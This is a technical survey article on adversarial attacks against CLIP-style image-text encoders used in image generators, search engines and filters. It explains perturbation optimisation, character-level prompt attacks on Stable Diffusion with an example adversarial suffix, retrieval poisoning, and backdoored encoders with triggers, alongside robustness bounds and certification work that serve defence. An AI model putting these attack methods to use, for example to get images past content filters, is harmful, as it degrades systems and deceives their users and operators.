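# Adversarial Attacks on Image-Text Encoders inside Image Generators, Search and Other Pipelines

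## Where image-text encoders sit in generators, search engines and other systems

An image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every input. Both networks map to the same space, where the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog" and farther from that of "a bowl of soup". CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. Training such an encoder is expensive, so many developers reuse an existing one. The same weights may then be used in an image generator, a photo search engine, a content filter and a chatbot.

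Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which a small, carefully chosen change to an input causes a disproportionately large change in the output. Systems that use the same encoder share this vulnerability. As Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness in Both Domains*, an attacker can prepare the change against CLIP alone and then use it on a system that contains CLIP. But the encoder is only one stage in most of these systems, which are pipelines where each model or program passes its output to the next. Later stages can cancel the effect of the attack or amplify it.

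### Training CLIP on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but this was slow. Matching whole captions to images was easier, and in their comparison it made training about four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered set of the caption's words.

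Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768, which gives 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. For every pairing the program computes the embedding similarity, the cosine of the angle between the image embedding u and the text embedding v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value lies between −1 and 1, and the length of the vectors has no influence on it. Multiplied by a scaling factor γ, which the network learns along with everything else, it becomes the score of the pairing, $s_{ij}=\gamma\cos(u_i,v_j)$. Training then minimises

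$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all captions in the batch, given the image; the second is the probability of the right image, given the caption. Both depend only on differences between scores, so a true pair has to score higher than the mismatched pairs but need not reach any particular similarity. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, found that encoders of this family place matching images and texts only loosely close together, and that an attacker can push an altered image much closer to a chosen text than any genuine match.

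CLIP's text encoder splits a caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, using only that token and the ones before it. The caption's embedding comes from the vector of the last token, which marks the end of the text. The other vectors are not used in the cosine similarity.

### Three readouts

Systems that contain CLIP seldom use all of it. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, distinguish three outputs that a developer can reuse: the text representation, the image embedding and the image-text score. The output a system uses is its readout.

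Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, takes the text representation. It is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and turns the noise into a picture over many steps. At each step a network estimates the noise still present in a compressed version of the picture, and the program subtracts some of it. The prompt steers this through a mechanism called cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced into such models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*:

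$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Every location in the unfinished picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and every token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The softmax turns the match between a query and the keys into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the values averaged with those weights. A patch where a dog is taking shape can in this way draw mainly on the token "dog". The program also runs the network on an empty text at every step, and extrapolates from the empty-text estimate towards the prompted one:

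$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+g\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

The example code in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* sets the guidance scale g to 7.5, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but also multiplies any error in the prompted estimate by 7.5.

According to the model card, the generator receives the "non-pooled" output of CLIP's text encoder. For version 1.5, *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) describes this output as a matrix of 77 rows, one per token position, and 768 columns. The embedding similarity of two prompts depends on only one position, so two prompts can have close embeddings while some of the other rows differ a good deal. Similarity is therefore an imperfect guide to how differently the generator will treat the two prompts.

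SDXL, the 2023 successor to earlier Stable Diffusion models, has two text encoders. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) joined the output of OpenAI's CLIP to that of a larger encoder from OpenCLIP, a family of open re-trainings of CLIP, so each token's vector grew from 768 numbers to 2,048. They also gave the generator the OpenCLIP encoder's pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt. An attacker who misleads the first encoder therefore still has to deal with the second.

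Systems that take a picture as input use the image embedding. Some generators produce a new image from the CLIP embedding of an existing one. Zhang and colleagues attack such a generator, and also a language model that receives image embeddings and answers in text. Most of today's chatbots with vision use more than a single vector per image. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, a vision encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, a small network converts these vectors, and the language model then processes them like word embeddings. The developers first trained the vision encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then trained all parts together on questions about images. The encoder's weights therefore differ from those of any public CLIP, and an attack prepared on public CLIP has to work despite that difference.

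Search engines, filters and classifiers use the image-text score. A search engine computes the embeddings of its whole image collection in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the images with the highest similarity. A classifier compares one image with several captions ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and picks the best match. A filter accepts or rejects an item by comparing its score with a threshold. The most consequential such filter may be the one used to build LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs. Its makers selected the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023). CompVis trained Stable Diffusion v1 on subsets of that collection. CLIP therefore shaped the generator both by selecting its training data and by encoding its prompts, but someone who types a prompt today can act only on the encoding.

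### Which systems still contain CLIP

Much of the attack literature concerns Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and SDXL, which process prompts only through encoders of the CLIP family. Most newer generators no longer rely on CLIP encoders alone. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from CLIP to T5, a Google language model trained only on text, and most recently to large language models or vision-language models.

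*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes two generators from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, that combine CLIP with T5. In FLUX.1, T5 supplies a vector for each token and CLIP supplies a single pooled vector for the whole prompt, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). An attack on the CLIP vector alone would leave the T5 vectors unchanged.

One plausible reason for the change is prompt length. *TextTIGER* (2025) gives the limits as 77 tokens for CLIP, 512 for T5 and 4,096 for Qwen-Image, which uses a Qwen model as its encoder. Users now ask for posters and slides full of text, and describing these can take more than 77 tokens. Another plausible reason is quality. Zeng and colleagues trained generators that differed only in their text encoders, which included FG-CLIP 2, a modern relative of CLIP. The best results came from T5Gemma, a descendant of T5. Adding FG-CLIP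 2 as a second encoder slightly raised the score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, from 84.66 to 85.72. But they concluded that a single strong encoder with a larger adapter (the small network that passes the encoder's output to the generator) can do better than a combination, and they built i1 without CLIP.

Three further releases follow the same pattern. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announces a generator coupled to a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen Qwen3-VL in the same role, and the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen Qwen3.5-9B.

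| Generator | Year | What encodes the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | CLIP | Podell and colleagues |
| SDXL | 2023 | CLIP and OpenCLIP | Podell and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | T5, with one pooled vector from CLIP | *Demystifying Flux Architecture* |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | CLIP and T5 | *TextTIGER* |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen | *TextTIGER* |
| FLUX.2 | 2025 | Mistral-3 (24B) | Black Forest Labs |
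| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 2026 | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| i1 | 2026 | T5Gemma-2B | Zeng and colleagues |
| MOSS-Image | 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | *MOSS-Image Technical Report* |

These pipelines still use CLIP. The Qwen team runs a CLIP filter over its raw training data and discards pairs with low similarity, so CLIP influenced what Qwen-Image-2.0 learned even though it does not process users' prompts. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) still tests the older generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 alongside newer models. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of closed generators such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. The closed systems in that study also rewrite the user's prompt before generating anything, so whatever encoder they contain receives text the user did not write.

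Much less is public about search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list retrieval among the standard uses of CLIP, and Xiang and colleagues were still studying CLIP for retrieval and reranking in 2026. Neither paper establishes which model any particular commercial search engine uses. Amazon offers its Titan embedding only as a service, so Zhang and colleagues had to attack it without seeing its weights or design. Results on search with open CLIP models are evidence about a type of system, and it would be rash to treat them as measurements of a named product.

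### Perturbations, budgets and access

A perturbation is a small change to an image or text, chosen to make a model err. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the budget usually limits the change to each colour value separately. These values run from 0 to 255, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a budget of 2/255, which lets each value move by at most two steps, a difference people will hardly notice. For text, they count the characters the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, so a budget of k = 1 allows one such edit.

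To find a perturbation δ for an image x, Zhang and colleagues minimise

$$1-\cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\,\theta(y)\big)$$

where θ is the encoder and y the text that the altered image should resemble. The program works out in which direction to shift each pixel value so that the expression falls, takes a small step, cuts back every value that has left the budget, and starts again. Characters cannot move by fractions, so attacks on text rely more on trial. One fast method from Abad Rocamora and colleagues puts a space at up to 50 random positions in turn, keeps the position that does most damage to the embedding, and then tries up to 50 random characters there.

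An attack with a small edit budget can still change the meaning of the text. Changing one letter can turn a word into a different word, and a generator that then draws the new object is responding correctly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore forbid edits that create new English words when they test generators and retrieval. Studies without such a rule will count some correct responses as successful attacks.

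Besides the budget, which limits what an attacker may change, attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the best direction for the perturbation exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. The attacker may then prepare the perturbation on a surrogate encoder, an open model that they hope resembles the hidden one, search for it through repeated queries, or start with a surrogate and refine the result with queries. In a pipeline, "white-box" may refer to the encoder alone. The white-box attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, knows everything about the encoder but nothing about the task that follows it.

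### Three attackers

The attacker may alter an input that a user is about to submit, or may be the user. For example, an attacker can spoil the picture a user generates by changing a few characters in the prompt, and a user can alter their own image so that it passes a content filter. In both cases the attack involves a single input used at a known time, and the attacker often has a fair idea of what the system will do with it.

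An attacker who adds an image or document to a searchable collection has a harder problem, because it has to rank highly for other people's queries, which he has never seen, against competing items he does not control. But he needs no access to any user. Zhang and colleagues note that recommender systems, and systems that retrieve documents before generating an answer, use databases that many people contribute to, so an attacker only has to upload an item to get in.

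The third attacker supplies the encoder itself, publishing a copy of CLIP that behaves normally until an input contains a trigger he chose. No perturbation budget limits him, because he has changed the model and can use as conspicuous a trigger as the setting allows. He cannot control which readout the downloader will use.

### When an encoder's error becomes the system's error

Zhang and colleagues divide a pipeline into two steps. The encoder turns the input into an embedding, e = θ(x), and the rest of the system turns the embedding into a result, y = φ(e). They object to studies that evaluate only the first step and count an attack as successful once the altered image's embedding is highly similar to that of the target text. They argue that an attack on a generator succeeds only if the generated picture shows the target. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker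 achieves the goal, can therefore differ considerably between the encoder and the end of the same pipeline.

Several things can prevent an encoder's error from affecting a system's final output. The system may use an encoder output that the attack did not affect. Three of the tampered encoders that Xiang and colleagues examined produced the attacker's intended result almost every time when a classifier used their image embeddings, but almost never in text-to-image retrieval. A second encoder may also supply the same information, as T5 does alongside CLIP in FLUX.1. MOSS-Image can use GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, to expand short requests into detailed instructions before they reach the generator. This may remove a misspelt word, though that is an untested guess. In search, the right image may lead by enough that even a large shift in the embedding does not change the results. If a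 query has a similarity of 0.30 with the right image and 0.15 with the next best, an attacker who lowers the first figure to 0.20 still leaves the right image ranked first.

If the next best image scores 0.29, however, a loss of 0.02 is enough to rank the wrong image first, so the user sees a failure even though the embedding has barely changed. In a generator, the guidance scale multiplies small differences at every step, and the change may be in rows of the text representation that the embedding similarity does not measure. The same shift in an embedding can therefore be harmless in one system and change the result in another, so a guarantee about the encoder extends to the result only if it includes some statement about φ.

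## Mathematical results on how an encoder's error carries over to the task

The simplest useful result limits how much the output of φ, the part of a system that comes after the encoder, can change when the embedding changes. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When one function feeds another, the constants multiply. If an encoder enlarges a perturbation at most tenfold and the next stage at most threefold, together they enlarge it at most thirtyfold. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies this to classifiers. If a classifier's decision stays the same for every embedding shift up to ε, and the encoder has constant L, the decision also stays the same for every input change up to ε/L.

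Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) note in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* that computing L is intractable for neural networks in general. They instead measure how far attacks move the embeddings of actual images, and prove what this implies for a task that uses those embeddings.

### A linear predictor on a fixed encoder

Their proofs cover predictors of the form f(x) = Wθ(x), where θ is the encoder and W is a matrix with one row per class. The score of class j is the inner product of row W_j with the embedding θ(x). Developers build such a predictor whenever they freeze a downloaded encoder and train only a final layer. CLIP has the same form when used as a classifier. In the notation of *Robust CLIP* (2024), its scores are inner products of the image embedding with fixed text embeddings, all normalized to length 1, so the text embeddings are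 the rows of W.

One theorem concerns the loss ℓ(f(x), y), a number that measures how bad the scores are when y is the right label. For image i, let r_i be the rise in loss under the worst perturbation within the budget ε, and let t_i be the largest shift that any such perturbation can cause in the embedding, measured as ordinary Euclidean length. For n images the theorem gives

$$\frac{r_1+\dots+r_n}{n}\;\le\;C\,L(W)\,\frac{t_1+\dots+t_n}{n}$$

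C is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and L(W) measures the size of the predictor's weights. For softmax cross-entropy, which is used in each half of CLIP's training objective, C is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W.

The proof starts with the loss, which changes by at most C times the largest change in any score. The change in score j is the inner product of W_j with the embedding shift, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. Multiplying these two limits and averaging over the images gives the result. To extend it from the n images to all images of the same kind, Nern and colleagues add a term $C_2\sqrt{\log(2/\rho)/(2n)}$, which shrinks as n grows. Here C₂ is the largest possible loss and ρ is the probability that the bound fails.

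Anyone can measure the embedding shift without labels and before choosing a task. FARE, the fine-tuning method proposed in *Robust CLIP*, aims to reduce this shift. The bound on the loss also depends on the size of the task's weights. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in training, the length of the longest row of weights in one setting fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. With CLIP, the scaling factor matters too. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) points out that a score of α times the cosine has Lipschitz constant α with respect to the text embedding. A large α therefore loosens the bound on the loss, but doesn't affect which class scores highest.

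The other theorem concerns the decision itself. Write s_j for the score of class j on the unaltered image, and suppose class y has the highest. No perturbation δ within the budget can change the decision as long as the shift stays below the normalised margin:

$$\|\theta(x+\delta)-\theta(x)\|\;<\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|}$$

The numerator is the lead of class y over class j. The attack changes this lead by the inner product of W_y − W_j with the shift in the embedding. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the lead shrinks by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ times the length of the shift, so class y stays ahead of class j if its original lead was larger than that. The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the nearest point where another class ties with y. The scaling factor α cancels out.

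### The same criterion for search

A search engine that ranks by embedding similarity is a linear predictor with one class per item. Let q be the query embedding and v₁, v₂, … the item embeddings, all of length 1, with item 1 ranked first. The item embeddings take the place of the rows of W, and an altered query with embedding q′ leaves item 1 in first place if

$$\|q'-q\|\;<\;\min_{j\neq 1}\frac{q\cdot v_1-q\cdot v_j}{\|v_1-v_j\|}$$

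Suppose two images score 0.31 and 0.27 for a query, and their embeddings are a distance of 1 apart. Their order cannot change if the query embedding moves by less than 0.04. For unit vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so a shift of 0.04 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9992, or an angle of 2.3 degrees. A cosine of 0.99 between the attacked and original queries corresponds to a shift of 0.14, more than three times that limit, so even a cosine this high does not guarantee that the order is preserved.

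The margin between two items depends on the distance between their embeddings as well as on the lead in score. If two near-identical photographs have embeddings 0.1 apart and scores 0.01 apart, their order is safe up to a shift of 0.1. Finding the fragile results therefore requires the distances between items as well as their scores. Recall@k is harder to disrupt than first place, because an item ranked first drops out of the first k results only if k others overtake it. It is therefore safe up to the k-th smallest of its pairwise margins.

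An attacker who uploads an item changes one item embedding v and leaves the query embedding q unchanged. The item's score can rise by at most the distance its embedding moves, so an item that starts with a score of 0.05 must move by at least 0.26 to match the 0.31 in the example. A query doesn't have to move as far, but perturbed images can move the required distance. Zhang and colleagues brought them closer to a chosen text than any genuine match was.

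### How loose the bounds are

Nern and colleagues tested two existing image classifiers rather than CLIP. Both had been trained on perturbed images, one from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one from ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They froze each network up to its last layer, trained a new linear layer for each of three other image datasets, and attacked the result with a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The table gives the measured embedding shift divided by the measured rise in loss, with the rise scaled by C·L(W) so that a tight bound would give 1. It also compares the share of images that withstood the attack with the share that met the margin criterion.

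| Encoder trained on | Task | Shift ÷ scaled rise in loss | Images that withstood the attack | Images that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 23 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 13 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 14 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 23 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 55 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

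Both theorems held in every setting, but the embedding term was about 12 to 55 times the scaled rise in loss. In the first row, the loss rose by 0.74, while the bound allows a rise of 8.6. Every image that met the margin criterion withstood the attack, as did many that did not.

Much of the slack comes from Cauchy-Schwarz, which assumes that the shift points in the most harmful direction. In 768 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has only about 3.6% of its length along any given line, so a random shift of 0.04 in the search example would typically change the lead by about 0.0014. The criterion is still exact as a statement about vectors, because some shift slightly longer than 0.04 always reverses the order. Whether any permitted change to the query produces that shift depends on the encoder, so the theorem can guarantee safety but cannot establish that an attack would succeed.

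The experiment also has a weakness in the opposite direction, because it measures the largest shift that a 20-step attack found, whereas the theorem requires the largest that exists. A better attack might find a larger shift, so meeting the criterion in this test does not prove that an image is safe.

The shift also varied greatly with the images. For the ImageNet encoder it was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and buildings), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose grey pictures of clothing Nern and colleagues had to enlarge from 28 to 256 pixels a side. An encoder's robustness figure therefore applies to the kind of image used to measure it, and a developer whose system searches X-rays or scanned drawings should measure it again.

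Further training also changes the figure. When Nern and colleagues trained the whole CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 instead of only a new last layer, the shift rose from 0.98 to 8.93 and accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. Doing the same with the ImageNet network raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%. The developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained its vision encoder together with the language model, so a measurement taken before that training could be too high or too low for the final encoder.

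### Robustness that a later task inherits

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) study what kind of training produces an encoder whose robustness carries over to later tasks. They prove their results for a sparse-coding model, a simplified account of how data arise, in which each input mixes d hidden features but only about k of them, far fewer than d, are present at a time. The network receives z = Mx + ξ, where x lists the features, M is a rotation and ξ is noise. The label depends on x through a linear or logistic rule. The encoder is one layer of nodes, each of which passes on only signals above a threshold.

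In this model, robustness depends on how many features each node responds to. A node that responds to several features switches on when any one of them is present, and an attacker can then use it to imitate the absent features. A small perturbation cannot switch on a node that responds to a single feature when that feature is absent. Both kinds of node fit clean data about equally well, so ordinary training favours neither, but training on perturbed inputs favours single-feature nodes.

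If each node of the pre-trained encoder responds to one feature, an attack of strength ε raises the loss on a later task by an amount of order ε√k, even when the developer trains the last layer only on clean data. Ordinary pre-training also has solutions that are optimal on clean data but for which the attack raises the loss much more. The proof shows that these solutions exist, but not how often training reaches them.

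The analysis makes the strong assumptions that the features are independent and symmetrically distributed and that the later task mixes them with the same M. The favourable result also assumes perfectly separated nodes. Xing and colleagues extend the analysis to contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes CLIP, but their network compares two noisy views of the same item and uses no captions. The same mechanism may also operate in CLIP, but the analysis does not estimate how large its effect would be there.

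The paper's experiments agree with the theory. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, then replaced its last layer and trained the new one. When both stages used clean images, the network correctly classified 95.5% of clean images and 0.1% of attacked ones, at a budget of 8/255. Training the encoder on perturbed images and the last layer on clean ones gave 84.7% and 42.9%. The reverse gave only 47.7% and 10.9%, so training the last layer on perturbed images could not make up for an encoder trained on clean ones. Both stages used CIFAR-10, which makes this an easy test of transfer, but the paper reports similar results after pre-training on CIFAR-100.

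### Certified classification and search

Turning the margin criterion into a proof requires a guaranteed limit on the embedding shift. Theory about CLIP does not necessarily provide one. For example, *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) bounds the classification error only on unaltered inputs. One way to obtain the limit is to design a network with a small Lipschitz constant, as *LipSim* (2023) did for a measure of image similarity. Another is randomised smoothing, which works with an existing encoder. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, embeds each noisy copy and averages the embeddings. Two images that differ little have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their average embeddings must be close.

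Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, applied this to searches that return the image nearest to a query image. For embeddings of length 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, the averaged encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, about 0.8 when σ is 1. Under their criterion, the search result stays in the right class as long as the shift is less than half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong item and the nearest right one. The difference is halved because a shift can lengthen one distance and shorten the other. For the scores of 0.31 and 0.27, this allows a shift of only 0.017, compared with 0.04 under the criterion above, which also uses the distance between the two items. To certify each image, Wu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100,000 noisy copies, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor with a ResNet50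 encoder.

The closest result for CLIP is recent. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove that the averaged embedding of an attacked image, $\hat\theta(x')$, satisfies

$$\cos\big(\hat\theta(x'),\theta(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, ε is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and S is (1 + c)/2, with c the average embedding similarity between the clean image and its noisy copies. For retrieval they combine this with the margin criterion for unit vectors, which again requires a cosine of 0.9992 in the example. At ε = 0 the right-hand side is simply c. The noise alone must therefore leave the average similarity above 0.9992, or the method cannot certify that search result against any attack at all.

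Xia and colleagues trained two small networks, one before and one after the frozen encoder, to reduce the effect of the noise. When they used COCO images to retrieve captions, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of the images. At their lowest noise setting, they could certify this result for 19.6% of images against perturbations of length 0.125, 16.8% at 0.25 and 0.1% at 0.375. The certified share was much higher for classification with a trained final layer and 50 ImageNet classes, at 79.0% of images for length 0.25 and 50.0% for 1.00. Their explanation is that many COCO captions describe similar scenes, so the best wrong caption is often close to the right one, while the trained classes lie far apart.

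These budgets are very small. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length 3.0. A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly, changes each value by about a sixth of 1/255. The retrieval certificates therefore cover much smaller perturbations than ordinary attack studies use, and they do not cover changes to typed queries.

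### Diffusion models and language models after the encoder

Nern and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover a non-linear φ. Lipschitz reasoning still works in principle for a diffusion model, which is strongly non-linear, but the constants compound from step to step. *Reflection-Guided Dynamics Rectification for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) bounds the gap between two generation runs that start from the same noise and differ in the strength of one control setting. The bound can grow exponentially with the network's Lipschitz constant.

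The same argument gives a bound for a changed prompt. Let c and c′ be the two text representations, and suppose the direction in which the picture moves at each moment changes by at most K per unit of change in the text representation and by at most L per unit of change in the unfinished picture. After a run of duration T the two pictures satisfy

$$\|x-x'\|\;\le\;K\,\|c-c'\|\,\frac{e^{LT}-1}{L}$$

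With illustrative values of T = 1 and L = 10, the fraction is about 2,200. A guidance scale of 7.5 also multiplies K by 7.5. A bound this large permits almost any picture. The real difference may be far smaller, because later steps can bring two runs back together, which the inequality does not account for.

Two related papers do not close this gap. *Condition Errors Refinement in Autoregressive Image Generation with Diffusion Loss* (2026) argues that when the condition guiding generation changes, the gradient of the picture's probability density changes at most in proportion. The paper assumes smoothness, and its proof uses a second derivative with respect to the picture where it needs a derivative with respect to the condition. *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) chains Lipschitz constants through a text-to-image model, but it does so for changes to the model's weights and does not give the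 size of the resulting constant.

Even with a good constant in the bound, experiments would be needed to find how similar an embedding must be to a target before a generator draws that target. The bound depends on how far the whole text representation shifts, which embedding similarity does not measure. It also limits only the distance between pictures, whereas the attacker cares whether the picture shows a cat.

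Language models present a similar obstacle. Xia and colleagues consider it too difficult and computationally demanding to certify a whole chatbot with vision, so they certify the encoder and test the rest with attacks. One of these tests shows that embedding similarity can be a poor guide to the chatbot's answer. They attacked 100 images with perturbations of up to 16/255, far larger than any certificate covers, and had the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 describe them. With the noise-averaged original encoder, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings was 0.588, and the attacker's intended description appeared in 3% of cases. With TeCoA, a hardened encoder, the similarity was higher, at 0.720, but the attack succeeded in 16% of cases. Cosine similarities from different encoders are not on a common scale, and the language model may use the two sets of embeddings differently.

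One can certify the answer directly by certifying its category instead of its full wording. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses another classifier to sort answers into categories such as harmful and harmless, then applies smoothing to the category. The guarantee requires a known limit on that classifier's error rate, and two answers in the same category may still describe the image quite differently.

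## Experiments on text-to-image generators attacked through the prompt

The mathematical bounds for a diffusion model allow almost any picture after a small change to the prompt, so researchers have to test the effect of a change by generating the picture. In most of these experiments, a search program alters a few characters of the prompt to move the text encoder's embedding as far as possible from the original. The generator runs only after the search is finished. It generates a picture from the altered prompt, and the researchers measure how well that picture matches the original prompt.

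Write τ for the text encoder, x for the original prompt and N(x) for the set of alterations that the budget allows. The attacker then looks for the altered prompt x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'\in N(x)}\;\cos\big(\tau(x),\tau(x')\big)$$

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) called this attack query-free because the attacker sends nothing to the generator while searching. An earlier method it cites needed 10,000 queries to the generator for each altered prompt. Testing a candidate on the encoder takes far less computation than generating a picture. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, which are public for CLIP, but doesn't need to know anything about the generator except which encoder it uses.

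In these experiments, the victim is the user who typed the prompt. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, point out that prompts often pass through third-party tools, such as autocomplete plugins, which could alter them. In a separate line of research, the user is the attacker and alters the prompt to get pictures past content filters.

### The 2023 pilot study

Zhuang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding a five-character string to the prompt, changing "A snake and a young man", for example, to "A snake and a young man C63RR". They compared three ways to find the characters. The greedy search picks the characters that lower the embedding similarity most. The genetic algorithm starts with 20 candidates, then keeps and mutates the better ones over 50 generations. Projected gradient descent treats the choice of a token as a continuous quantity and follows the gradient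 for 100 steps.

The researchers used 20 simple scenes from ChatGPT as prompts and generated ten pictures for each. They scored the pictures with CLIPScore, the embedding similarity of a picture and a text. They also ran a targeted version of the attack, meant to remove one object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. For that version, they compared the picture with the text "This is a photo of" followed by the object.

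| Characters added | Match with the original prompt, untargeted attack | Match with the object to be removed, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Five at random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient search | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters made almost no difference, so the damage depends on which five characters are added. For the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the genetic algorithm found a string beginning with E that, when added to the end, made the generator draw robots. The researchers suspected that "wall" and "E" together had evoked the film *WALL-E*. But the score was 0.293 for the original prompt, 0.297 with a plain "E" added, 0.291 with "WALLE" added, and 0.285 with "wall" changed to "wall-E". With the string from the search, it was 0.217.

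The targeted version restricts the objective to those dimensions of the embedding that seem to encode the object. ChatGPT wrote ten sentences ending in, say, "and a young man". The researchers removed that ending from each and recorded the difference $d_i$ between the embeddings with and without it. They kept dimension j if

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}(d_{i,j})\Big|>0.9\,n$$

With n = 10, all ten differences must have the same sign. If the signs were independent coin tosses, each dimension would have a 1 in 512 chance of passing, so only one or two of the 768 dimensions would pass by chance. The search then minimises the cosine over only the selected dimensions.

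The scores support the claim that the object becomes less recognisable. Only example pictures support the claim that the rest of the picture survives, because the researchers did not score the remaining content. An attack that ruined the whole picture would have scored equally well. The study also reports average scores instead of the share of pictures that went wrong, and the model that produces them is itself a CLIP model, whose biases a later section discusses.

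### Appended characters and damaged words

In CLIP's text encoder, later tokens do not affect earlier ones, so adding a separate string after "A black bicycle against a brick wall" leaves the vectors for those words exactly the same. The only rows of the text representation that change are those for the added string, the end marker and the padding that fills the matrix up to 77 rows. After a seven-word prompt there are about 69 such rows, and cross-attention can draw on all of them. A long prompt leaves fewer, which may make it harder to attack this way.

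Later measurements fit that guess. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, ran the pilot's methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two larger sets of prompts. The short prompts had the form "A photo of" plus one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ChatGPT-4 wrote the long ones. On short prompts, the genetic version lowered CLIPScore only from 0.279 to 0.257. On long prompts, it lowered the similarity between the embeddings of the original and attacked prompts to 0.80, but CLIPScore stayed at 0.318. These runs were baselines for a competing attack, so a more careful implementation might have done better. Still, the pilot's 20 prompts were clearly too few to establish the size of the effect.

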